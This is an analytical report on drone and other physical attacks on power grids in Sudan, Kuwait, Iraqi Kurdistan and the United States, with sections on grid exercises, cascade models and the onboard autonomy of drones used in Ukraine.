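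The clearest link between attacks on power supplies and disease comes from Sudan. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported that daily cholera cases in Khartoum State rose from 90 to 815 between 15 and 25 May 2025, after repeated attacks on power plants had made water shortages worse. Cholera was already spreading in the country, and the war had damaged clinics and displaced millions of people. The blackouts probably made the outbreak worse, but nobody can say how many of the cases they caused.

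Sudan's government and Emergency Lawyers blame the RSF for the attacks of autumn 2026. The RSF did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The official who blamed the RSF for the Khartoum strike spoke anonymously, while the state company acknowledged only "serious damage and technical faults" and gave no cause. Both sides use drones, but these strikes hit towns and power stations in army-held territory, so the RSF is by far the most likely attacker.

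### Kuwait and the wider Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Power, Water Desalination Plants Damaged by Iranian Attack* (2026) includes a tally of about 7,028 attacks on Gulf states by early June, roughly three-quarters of them by drone. The newspaper compiled the tally from official statements, and it is approximate because the totals for individual countries add up to 6,737. Iran's targets included Qatar's main export terminal for liquefied natural gas, which it attacked with both drones and missiles, according to Axios.

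The effects on electricity are best documented in Kuwait, where falling debris from intercepted missiles and drones caused some of the early damage. On 24 March, debris put seven overhead lines out of service, causing partial blackouts. MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern energy, reported that crews had repaired four of the lines by the end of the day. Middle East Online's *Drone debris knocks out six Kuwait power transmission lines* probably describes the same incident, but it reports six lines and mentions only drones. Some homes lost power for up to six hours, and hospitals and desalination plants ran on emergency generators.

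Iran also hit power plants directly. An attack on the night of 29–30 March killed an Indian worker at a power and desalination plant, according to a Kuwaiti news report in the archive of Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. In early April, Kuwait's electricity ministry said a drone attack had damaged two plants and shut down two generating units. A ceasefire on 8 April brought relative calm for several weeks.

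The grid was in most danger in July, after the ceasefire collapsed. On 17 July, after American attacks on power infrastructure in Iran, Kuwait said that an Iranian attack had started a fire and disabled several units at a power and water plant (Naharnet's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks including on infrastructure* (2026)). Iran struck again the next day and hit several more plants on 20 July. Temperatures were above 45°C, and MEES described the power sector as "already fragile".

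Even so, MEES reported on 24 July that outages had been minimal. The ministry asked residents to use less electricity between 11 am and 5 pm, when demand peaks, and people turned down their air conditioning. A spokeswoman said consumption had fallen below projected levels, which had helped keep services stable (Gulf Times' *Kuwaitis ration electricity as Iran hits power grid* (2026)). In September the electricity minister said the grid had held through the attacks and the summer heat (Arab Times' *Kuwait's grid holds despite Iran attacks, record summer heat* (2026)). These are the ministry's assessments of its own work, but the MEES report supports its account for July.

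Water was a particular worry because most of Kuwait's eight large power plants also desalinate seawater, according to Argus Media, an energy news company. A hit on one of these plants can reduce the supply of both electricity and drinking water. A senior ministry official had described water reserves as good in June (Arab Times' *Kuwait power grid stability holds despite attack fallout* (2026)). The loss of electricity has caused much less documented harm to civilians in Kuwait than in Sudan.

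Kuwait's government blames Iran for all of these attacks, and there is little reason to doubt it. Iran said in July that it was attacking American assets in Kuwait, in effect admitting that it fired at the country but disputing the targets. According to CNA's *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants* (2026), two officials told the AFP news agency that Iran had threatened to "black out" the whole region if the United States struck its power plants.

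On 22 November, Iran began rolling power cuts of about two hours, daily or every other day (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran to ration electricity as war hits energy network*). Its president said American and Israeli strikes had worsened the energy shortage, and the country has struggled to restore gas-processing capacity it lost in March (The National, *Iran's President works in dimly lit office as power cuts imposed*, 2026). But Iran also rationed electricity in earlier years because its plants lacked fuel. The United States and Israel have many weapons heavier than drones, so Iran's power cuts are weak evidence about what drones can do.

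### Iraqi Kurdistan

On 8 November 2026 an attack stopped production at Khor Mor, a gas field that supplies power plants in Iraq's Kurdistan region. The regional electricity ministry said the attack had cut generation by about 2.8 GW, according to Reuters' *Iraq's Khor Mor gas field suspends output after drone attack, operator says* (2026). That is two and a half times as much power as all of Sudan was producing before the late October attacks. The power plants lost their fuel but, as far as is known, were not damaged.

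The ministry gave the loss in gigawatts, which isn't enough to calculate how many people were affected without knowing how the ministry shared out the remaining supply. In *Attack knocks Khor Mor field offline, threatening weeks of power cuts*, Van Heuvelen (2026) expected the damage to stop gas production for weeks. The operator, Dana Gas, reported a fire but no injuries to its staff. There is little information on how the outage affected hospitals or water supplies.

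Nobody claimed the attack. Kurdish officials have blamed Iran-backed militias for earlier attacks on the field, and Van Heuvelen treats this one as a sign that Iraq's government has little control over armed groups. Both points make a militia the obvious suspect, but neither is evidence of who launched this drone.

The weapon is also uncertain. Dana Gas called it a "suspected" drone attack, while two sources in the electricity ministry told Reuters that a single drone had caused the fire. If they are right, this strike removed more generation than any other drone strike described here, mainly because so many power plants relied on one gas field.

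Dana Gas also shut down the field's main facilities in July because of what it called credible security threats, and restarted them later that month. A count of successful strikes alone would leave out this lost production.

### Why the effects differed

| Attack in 2026 | Who is blamed | Reported loss | Reported or expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 24 March | Iran | Seven power lines | Hours for some homes; four lines back the same day |
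| Kuwait, 17–20 July | Iran | Several generating units | Minimal outages |
| Khartoum, 27 October | RSF | Up to 60% of the city's supply | More than 12 hours in large areas |
| Elsewhere in Sudan, 28 October–1 November | RSF | A 500 MW plant and three towns' substations | Effects expected for months |
| Iraqi Kurdistan, 8 November | Unknown; militias suspected | 2.8 GW of generation | Gas production expected to stop for weeks |

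Air defence is the most obvious difference between Kuwait and Sudan, but it cannot fully explain why Kuwait's outages were short. Gulf forces intercepted most of the weapons Iran fired. In Sudan, drones reached power stations and substations in several army-held states within a week, and one of the strikes also hit an army air defence hangar. However, Iranian weapons reached Kuwait's power plants on four consecutive days in July, and most people still had electricity.

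Spare capacity helps explain why. Kuwait had 19.63 GW of installed capacity, according to MEES, so losing a 500 MW plant would reduce the total by 2.5%. In Sudan, 500 MW was equal to 45% of what the country was generating, although the plant there may not have been running at full power. Kuwait had also worked with the authority that links the Gulf states' grids to increase the amount of power it could transmit. Sudan, by contrast, got more than 70% of its electricity from the Merowe Dam after the late October attacks.

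Kuwait's margin was sometimes tight. Its installed capacity had shrunk since 2021, and the March attacks came before the season of highest demand. In July the public made up for some of the lost generation by using less electricity. That option hardly exists in Sudan, where most people had little electricity left to save. Some Sudanese have bought solar panels, but a typical household system costs nearly $5,000, which few families can afford.

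Money and spare parts affect how long the damage lasts. In August 2026 a fire put the network linked to the Merowe Dam completely out of service, and Sudan had to wait for parts from abroad (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Merowe Dam Outage Brings Sudan’s Power Crisis Back Into Focus* (2026)). The energy minister could not say when power would return. The dam, the country's main source of electricity, was supplying power again by 1 November, less than three months after the fire.

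Kuwait's wealth does not explain all of the difference in repair times. Its fastest repairs were to overhead lines, whereas Sudan lost transformers, which usually take much longer to replace. MEES warned in March that Kuwait, too, could struggle to rebuild lost capacity if its plants were damaged. It is not clear how quickly the units damaged in July returned to service.

Kuwait had stronger air defences, more spare capacity and more money than Sudan, so comparing the two does not show which of these mattered most. But the number of drones launched is a poor predictor of how much power a country loses. Kuwait had only brief or local outages despite facing 1,194 missile and drone attacks by early June, while one strike cut power to much of Khartoum. However, most of the weapons fired at Kuwait were probably aimed at targets other than its power supply.

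Successful attacks are also more likely to be reported than failed ones. A drone that misses a substation in rural Sudan is unlikely to make the news. No one has published the number of drones that the RSF launched at the grid, so it is impossible to calculate a hit rate like the 6 to 20% that analysts have estimated for Russia's drones.

### What kind of drone, and who supplied it

These reports use "drone attack" for strikes with very different weapons. A local security committee said the drone that struck Shendi, in northern Sudan, was carrying four missiles. A drone that fires missiles is usually a larger aircraft that returns to base and costs far more than a one-way attack drone. If the RSF used such aircraft for many of its strikes, Sudan's blackouts are strong evidence that drones can disable a weak grid, but poor evidence that low-cost drones can. The reports seldom describe the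 aircraft in enough detail to tell which kind the RSF used.

In Kuwait, drone damage is hard to separate from missile damage. The ministry attributed the April damage to drones, but the debris in March came from both, and reports on the July attacks mostly refer only to "attacks" or "strikes". The July attacks strained Kuwait's grid the most, but it is unclear how much of that strain drones caused.

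Sudan's foreign ministry said on 31 October that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had supplied the drones and that the RSF had launched them from Ethiopia. The UAE has repeatedly denied arming the RSF, and Sudan's government, as a party to the war, has an interest in blaming a foreign state. In January 2024, a UN panel of experts described earlier allegations of Emirati military support for the RSF as credible, which makes the accusation more plausible. But the panel made that finding more than two years before the attacks of 2026, so it does not establish where these drones came from.

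Iraqi militias described as "Iranian-backed" may receive money, training, weapons or political support from Iran. Even if one of them attacked Khor Mor, Iran may not have provided the drone or known about the plan. Iran's role in Kuwait is much simpler, because it used its own weapons.

Diplomatic pressure and arms embargoes could reduce the attacks if the RSF depends on drones delivered by a foreign government, but they would do much less if it assembles drones from commercial parts. The public evidence does not show how much of the RSF's supply comes from each source, so it is unclear how far the attacks would fall if foreign deliveries stopped.

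The RSF is also a poor model for a small group in a country at peace, because it has fought a national army for more than three years and has captured cities. The attack on Khor Mor looks more like what governments elsewhere fear, since it may have involved a single drone and nobody has admitted to it. But it happened in a region where armed groups have had years of foreign support and the government has struggled to control them.

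## Incidents, plots and exercises in countries at peace

In countries at peace, most people who damage electricity grids on purpose use guns, fire or tools. Such attacks have left homes without power for days, while no known drone plot against the American grid has cut off anyone's electricity. The United States publishes detailed figures on grid incidents, but the totals combine blackouts, thefts and reports of strangers taking photographs.

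### What the American figures count

Electricity companies in the United States must report emergencies and disturbances to the Department of Energy. WSOC-TV (2023), a North Carolina television station, counted 96 incidents of physical attack, vandalism, suspicious activity or sabotage in these reports for 2020, 91 for 2021 and 163 for 2022. *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (Morehouse, 2024) reported 185 mostly physical attacks or threats in 2023, a record at the time.

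Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023) breaks the 2022 total down into 80 cases of vandalism, 57 of suspicious activity, 25 physical attacks and one case of sabotage. A senior official told Axios that "suspicious activity" can include people photographing energy sites, or people or drones approaching without notice. The published categories do not count drone incidents separately.

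The labels are also a poor guide to severity. In December 2022 someone shot at electrical equipment in Moore County, North Carolina, and thousands of residents had no power for nearly a week. WSOC-TV found that the local utility, Duke Energy, had filed the attack as vandalism, a category that mostly covers much smaller events. A count of only that year's "physical attacks" would therefore omit one of the worst.

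Part of the problem is that companies usually have to report incidents before police know who was responsible or why. The federal form, which OMB.report reproduces, covers deliberate damage, physical threats and suspicious devices or activity. Companies must report these within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, whichever is later.

A single organisation's reporting can also change the total. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western North American grid, counted 220 physical security incidents there in 2024, up from 107 in 2023. WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) attributes the increase largely to one organisation that reported many more minor incidents. The vast majority of cases were crimes that had no effect on the grid, so reporting only that incidents had doubled would mislead readers. Still, the western figure alone is higher than the national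 total that Morehouse gave for 2023.

The industry keeps a second set of records at the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which collects reports of threats and passes warnings to its members. Those members serve more than 85% of North American electricity meters, but they share information voluntarily and much of it stays on a secure site. Michael Ball, who heads the centre, told Congress on 2 December 2025 that it knew of no "specific, credible and imminent" cyber or physical threat to the grid (Ball 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

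### Blackouts from gunfire and arson

Berlin has had two large blackouts from suspected or confirmed arson. The first, in September 2025, cut power to 50,000 households. On 3 January 2026 left-wing activists started a fire that cut power to 45,000 households for five days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare* (2026). The second blackout lasted several times as long as the one in Khartoum after the drone strike of 27 October 2026, although many more people live in the parts of Khartoum that lost power. Germany is rich and at peace, and it plans its grid to the N-1 standard, but none of this prevented either blackout.

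The attackers' motives vary. Axios reported in March 2023 that prosecutors had charged a man in San Jose, California, with bombing two transformers, and two other people, one of them the founder of a neo-Nazi group, with plotting to destroy energy infrastructure around Baltimore. In the most recent American case, a man pleaded guilty to attacking substations in the Pacific Northwest and stealing firearms (McClallen, 2026, *Power Grid Attacker Pleads Guilty, Faces Up to 20 Years*). The motive for most incidents never becomes public, and the Department of Energy does not track how many lead to prosecution.

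These cases are the baseline for judging the risk from drones. A few people can already cut power to tens of thousands of homes for days without using aircraft. The risk from drones is therefore how much more frequent or damaging they would make attacks. Protection against fire and gunfire would be worth having even if there were never a drone attack on a substation.

### Two drone cases in the United States

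In 2020 a drone crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania. The following year, federal agencies warned state and local officials that someone appeared to have modified it to "specifically target energy infrastructure", according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. There was no reported damage to the power supply, and there have been no publicly known charges.

It is unclear who flew the drone. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a policy brief from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, blames "far-right accelerationists", extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. Utility Dive's account of the federal warning names no suspect or movement. The brief also calls the target a power station, when it was a substation. The attribution is weak unless investigators have unpublished evidence, and the purpose of the flight is itself an inference from the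 drone's condition.

Skyler Philippi, of Columbia, Tennessee, planned for months to attack an electrical substation in Nashville with a drone carrying explosives. Federal agents arrested him in November 2024. The Justice Department said he was dedicated to white supremacist ideology and to destroying critical infrastructure.

The Columbia man had watched the site and prepared a drone, but the people he took for accomplices were working for the FBI. According to Nashville Scene, a local newspaper, the informants had supplied the explosive devices, which were inert, and agents arrested him just before the launch. In September 2025 he pleaded guilty to attempting to destroy an energy facility and attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that in American law includes ordinary bombs (Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*). He faced up to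 life in prison, and the court set sentencing for January 2026.

The case is strong evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of ability. Philippi never obtained a working explosive, and nobody knows whether he would have found one without the informants. He might have given up, hurt himself or met a real supplier. No jury considered the question, because he pleaded guilty. It is also unknown whether a working device would have caused a blackout, or how long the blackout would have lasted.

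### Why plots and sightings are hard to count

When police infiltrate a plot, the case produces charge sheets, press releases and recorded conversations. Abandoned plans leave no record, and attackers who escape leave damage but no explanation. Published cases therefore over-represent people who failed or trusted an informant, and they do not show that nearly all plotters are incompetent.

People sentenced in connection with plots against the grid are sometimes convicted of other offences, so a search for convictions for attacking energy facilities would miss them. For example, five defendants with white supremacist ties were sentenced in connection with a plot against energy facilities, and one of them received seven years for making an illegal short-barrelled rifle (Justice Department, *Defendants with Ties to White Supremacy Sentenced in Connection with Plot*).

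This bias affects the record of blackouts less than the record of plots. A group can hide a plan, but thousands of people notice when the power goes off, and an attacking drone usually leaves wreckage. If drones had caused several blackouts in the United States, the public would very probably know about at least one. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such attacks have been rare or ineffective there. It is much weaker evidence of how many people have considered one, and investigators could still miss an attempt that did no damage.

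Many reported drone sightings may not involve a hostile drone, or any drone. Paterson and Khalil cite at least 57 drone incursions over two dozen American nuclear sites between 2015 and 2019, and about 350 over 100 military installations in 2024. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a log of such reports. Several recent entries, listed as "unresolved", describe seeing in the dark coloured lights of a kind that ordinary aircraft also carry. In one case from 2026, a worker reported a drone, but neither the security staff nor the state police who responded saw it. Other entries are harder to dismiss because security officers and local police both saw the aircraft.

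Even a confirmed drone may belong to a hobbyist. Melissa Swisher of SkySafe told Utility Dive that most incidents near critical infrastructure appear to involve surveillance or reconnaissance. SkySafe sells drone tracking, so it benefits if utilities suspect hostile intent. Swisher may be right, but the purpose of a flight is a guess when nobody has identified the operator.

### The GridEx VIII exercise

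Because there have been so few real attacks to study, the industry also learns from exercises. The largest in North America is GridEx, which E-ISAC's parent organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), has held every two years since 2011. NERC sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. According to SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*, the eighth exercise simulated a coordinated attack by a hostile state. It therefore did not test what a few people with consumer drones could do.

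GridEx VIII had two parts. On 18 and 19 November 2025, staff across North America responded to simulated cyber and physical attacks, which a control team sent out as a scripted series of events. On 20 November, executives talked through a crisis in a tabletop exercise. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents community-owned utilities. SecurityWeek (2025) attributes part of the increase to new ways of participating, so the growth does not directly measure how worried the industry is.

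In the tabletop part of the exercise, several drones struck a nuclear generating station and a transformer station, and the damage led to extensive load shedding, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*. NERC published its findings on 2 March 2026 in a report that covers both parts of the exercise (American Public Power Association, 2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran two days earlier, and the Department of Homeland Security was reportedly urging energy companies to increase security.

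Participants found the law confusing. Government agencies had issued varied guidance on drones, and companies could not easily tell which detection equipment they were allowed to use or what help they could expect during an attack. NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to specify which equipment was lawful and what support they would provide. It also wanted clear rules for restricting flights over critical sites.

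Stopping a drone in the air is legally harder than detecting one. American aviation law treats drones like any other aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration grants very few exceptions. Kimberly Mielcarek, a NERC vice president, told Utility Dive that companies fear the penalties and can act only once a drone has landed, when the damage may already be done. A law signed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, expanded the powers of state and local police to stop drones, but utilities are still asking for their own authority.

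ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* also lists recommendations on coordination. One is that military bases and power companies agree on how much electricity the bases need and what could interrupt it. Another is that reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across wide areas, communicate better in a large emergency with the council of chief executives that deals with the federal government. Earlier GridEx reports had also found weaknesses in communication. Ball told Congress that the industry had reviewed its emergency procedures in response, but the problem has evidently persisted.

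The legal findings are the most reliable result of the exercise, because the laws that confused participants in November 2025 were real and did not depend on the scenario. The organisers of a tabletop exercise decide what the attack destroys, so the load shedding was an assumption. The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, whether the drones would have reached their targets or how much power the region would have lost.

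Participants also knew the exercise was coming. The Bonneville Power Administration (2025), a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity in the Pacific Northwest, says its staff began receiving emails a week before the two-day event to prepare them for it, with the word "Exercise" three times in the subject line. Real attacks come without notice, perhaps at night or on a holiday, and the first reports are often wrong. Performing well in GridEx shows that a team knows its procedures, but Ukraine's experience is a better source on how a team would cope with surprise, exhaustion or weeks of repeated damage.

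### Why models disagree about how far failures spread

Engineers use computer models to estimate how much of a grid an attack would shut down. Their estimates vary widely, mainly because of cascades, in which one failure shifts electricity onto other equipment, which then overloads or disconnects.

The simplest models represent the grid as points and links, and calculate which places are cut off when links are removed. They run quickly but leave out how electricity flows. It spreads over every available path, so a failure can overload distant equipment while leaving nearby areas unaffected. More realistic models calculate how the flows change after each failure, but many still assume that voltage stays within limits. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was largely a failure of voltage control, so a model that calculated only overloads could have missed it.

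Detailed simulations follow the grid from moment to moment and can include voltage. They require accurate data on how thousands of machines and safety devices respond, much of which companies keep confidential for good reason. Outside researchers have to use invented grids or fill the gaps with estimates, so two competent teams can reach different results from the same starting failure.

The results are sensitive to how many further failures each failure causes. If that number averages *r*, where *r* is less than one, a single failure leads to an average of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) failures in total.

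| Average further failures caused by each failure (*r*) | Expected total from one initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

A small increase in *r*, from 0.9 to 0.95, doubles the expected damage. Large cascades are too rare for anyone to estimate *r* that precisely from past blackouts. In a real grid, *r* also changes with the weather, the time of day and spare capacity, and it can rise during a cascade as the remaining equipment takes on more load.

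Operators' decisions add more uncertainty. If operators shed load within minutes, they may stop a cascade that would otherwise spread across a region. In some models, operators react quickly and correctly. Other models leave out their response, and these often produce the most pessimistic results.

Most of these models also estimate how far a blackout spreads but not how long it lasts, which depends on repairs and spare parts. Claims that a handful of attacks would black out a whole country, or that a modern grid would hardly be affected, rest on assumptions about all of these things. The war in Ukraine provides a partial test of such claims. Operators there have mostly kept the national grid running, with rotating power cuts, through years of attacks on many sites at once. Simultaneous damage therefore does not automatically bring down a grid, though Ukraine's operators have had far more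 practice than any others.

### How fast the threat is growing

Paterson and Khalil are the most worried, arguing that the number of violent plots involving drones "has increased sharply over the past five years" and that domestic extremists are copying methods from the battlefield. Consumer drones have become cheaper and easier to fly, 3D printing makes them easier to modify, and they think AI-assisted navigation reduces the skill an operator needs. They accept that domestic groups will not be as capable as armies.

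Their evidence for the increase is a list of cases rather than an annual count. These are the cases they describe from 2016 to 2025, excluding those that involve armed groups on battlefields and drone sightings with no known motive.

| Year | Place | Target | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Venezuela | President Nicolás Maduro | Drones launched; he survived |
| 2019 | New Zealand | Mosques in Christchurch | Drone used only to watch the sites before a shooting |
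| 2020 | Pennsylvania | Substation | Drone crashed |
| 2021 | Iraq | Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi | Drones launched; he survived |
| 2023 | United Kingdom | None named | Arrest of a student building a drone for Islamic State |
| 2024 | Arizona | Pride parade | Arrest during planning |
| 2024 | Tennessee | Substation | Arrest before launch |
| 2024 | United States | Donald Trump | Drone used only for reconnaissance |
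| 2025 | Belgium | Elected officials | Plot foiled |
| 2025 | Australia | None named | Seven arrests |

Three of the cases fall in the first five years and seven in the second. This is consistent with a sharp rise, but the numbers are very small. If plots had been equally likely in both periods, at least seven of the ten would still fall in the second about 17% of the time. The list is also neither complete nor random. Paterson and Khalil mention an FBI warning from 2022 about several other domestic plots that they do not describe, and recent cases are easier to find than old ones. Police have also been looking harder for drones, which would raise arrests even if the number of plotters stayed the same.

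Attempts that got as far as a launch did not increase. There were two in the first five years, in Venezuela and Pennsylvania, and one in the next five, in Iraq. All the growth comes from plots that police stopped, which rose from none to five. More people may be trying and getting caught, or police may be finding plots earlier, including some that would never have led to an attack. The list does not show which explanation is right, but if more people are trying, a single lapse by the police could let an attack through.

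Only two of the ten cases involved electricity, and most of the others involved politicians or crowds. A country could therefore face a growing danger from drones without much change in the danger to its grid. The Australian Federal Police funded the project behind the brief, which counts the Australian arrests among its warning signs. Police forces have an interest in the conclusion that they need more powers and equipment, though that is no reason to reject the analysis.

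The war with Iran has given governments a newer reason for concern. Ball's statement that E-ISAC knew of no imminent threat came almost three months before the war began. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* says that Iran has no long-range weapons able to damage energy sites inside the United States, but that pro-Iranian groups in the country could use drones as weapons. This warning is about the groups' capability, not a specific plan.

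On this evidence, interest in using drones for violence has probably grown, but most attacks on power supplies in countries at peace still involve arson or gunfire. Ten cases are too few to support the phrase "increased sharply". A second drone launch against a grid site, or a plotter who obtained a working weapon without an informant's help, would be stronger evidence than another year of rising incident reports.

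## What onboard AI does in drones now in use

Ukraine is the best place to check Paterson and Khalil's claim about AI and operator skill, because both armies there fly large numbers of drones with some onboard autonomy. In most of them, the software takes over only after a person has chosen the target. Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### What the software does

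Navigation software helps a drone stay on its route when satellite positioning is unreliable. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees described long-range drones that could fly parts of their route autonomously, though on one of the most successful models a person still controlled most of the final approach.

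Target-following software works near the end of the flight. The operator selects something on the video screen, such as a vehicle or a bunker, and the drone keeps heading for it even if the connection drops. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The software doesn't need to identify what it is following. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the version on the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced Russian drone, does not distinguish an armoured vehicle from any other moving object.

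Recognition software sorts objects into classes. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent in autumn 2025 that Ukrainian systems could tell a tank from a person. Nobody had found a way to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

A drone that combined these functions could find and attack a target without human involvement, which is what people usually mean by a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS found, however, that Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" and that its military often used the word to mean simply "unmanned".

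### What is common and what is still on trial

Target-following went from rare to common in about two years. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it acquired that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale, and quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw". By that autumn the Kyiv Independent described AI, mostly in the form of target-following, as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use of target-following on longer-range fixed-wing drones began in 2026. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

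Definitions account for some of this apparent change. The Institute for the Study of War does not count target-following as full AI, because a person still has to choose the target. An army could therefore use target-following widely without meeting the institute's standard for full AI.

Recognition is harder to assess because the claims conflict. CSIS put the average recognition distance in combat at 1 kilometre. Two months later, the manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The two may have been describing different equipment. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a trial in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* in which seven companies' drones had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. That requirement would have been easy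 to meet if drones normally recognised targets at 1 kilometre in combat.

Full autonomy is mostly at the trial stage, with one likely exception. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that in March 2025 Bondar believed nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists had examined V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 and found no communications equipment through which an operator could have controlled them.

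Wreckage is the best available evidence on onboard AI because manufacturers cannot exaggerate what is physically there. But Ukrainian agencies choose which findings to publish, and intercepted drones are ones that failed. The absence of remote-control equipment shows that nobody was steering the drone, but not how or how well it selected a target.

To assess whether V2U drones select their own targets, Bondar relies on reports of how they behaved. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us intercepted in June and July still had a communications link, so a person may have redirected the group in May. Independent target selection is plausible but not proven.

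Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that Ukraine has tested one. The government has not confirmed the claim, which was made by Alexander Kokhanovskyy. The journal also says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. The ban can't cover all AI, since drones use target-following mainly in that stage, so it presumably covers the decision to attack.

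People who build these systems for Ukraine describe partial autonomy. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, one developer for the National Guard said both sides were capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely. Another called the current state "task-level autonomy". Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told the AP that the goal was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. That is a forecast by a leader seeking support, and it does not describe drones now in use.

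Some of the boldest claims about onboard AI are advertising. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drones that coordinate in swarms. Bondar found no public evidence that it ever fielded them, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm any use. Another Russian manufacturer, ZALA, reported that its Lancet drone had hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a human pilot had probably flown the final approach. Bondar also suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, and told the Kyiv Independent that an AI system "sounds really cool and sexy" to buyers.

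### Claimed gains in hit rate

The best-known figure, from CSIS, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these numbers. Their agreement adds only limited support, because people who use or sell the same technology may repeat a figure they have all heard.

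Two other sources give a similar rate with AI but different baselines. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for FPV drones, gave the Kyiv Independent preliminary results from one brigade that used his products. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a much higher baseline.

| Who gives the figure | Hit rate without AI | Hit rate with AI | Implied improvement |
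|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times |
| The Fourth Law, on one brigade | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | 1.6 to 2.7 times |

CSIS describes the gain in strike success as three to four times, which fits only the upper end of its baseline. If 10% of strikes succeeded before, the gain would be seven or eight times.

Operator skill may explain why the baselines differ. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Kirichenko's baseline matches the rate for highly skilled operators. If skill does explain the difference, the software helps an average operator far more than an expert.

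No independent test is known to support any of these rates, and it is often unclear which flights they include. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 50 on the way and hits targets with 40 of the rest, its hit rate is 40% of all launches but 80% of the drones that got close enough to use target-following. Comparing that 80% with an older rate for all launches would overstate the benefit of target-following.

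Crews may also save the better drones for clear weather and large, visible vehicles. CSIS's interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, so a tank that was hit was not necessarily destroyed.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that the number of successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in less than a year. This is good evidence that use was spreading, but it does not show whether accuracy improved, because the hit rate would be unchanged if Ukraine also launched ten times as many AI-guided drones.

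A convincing test would randomly give the same crews drones with and without target-following software and count every launch. An army at war has little time for this and good reasons to keep the results secret. The software very probably helps, since both armies keep paying for it and front-line units keep using it, but how much it helps is much less certain.

### Moving vehicles and fixed power stations

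Autonomy is most useful against a moving target, because software on the drone can react without the delay in the operator's video, which may arrive two to three seconds late. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, and its driver can turn, speed up or pull in under trees before the operator sees it happen.

The software has had the most trouble with moving targets. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In 2025 Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones still could not reliably hit moving targets.

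Performance has probably improved since then. RSIS reports that outside analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by Ukraine's intermediate-range drones, which have semi-autonomous guidance. This count is better evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but the hit rate can't be calculated without the number of launches.

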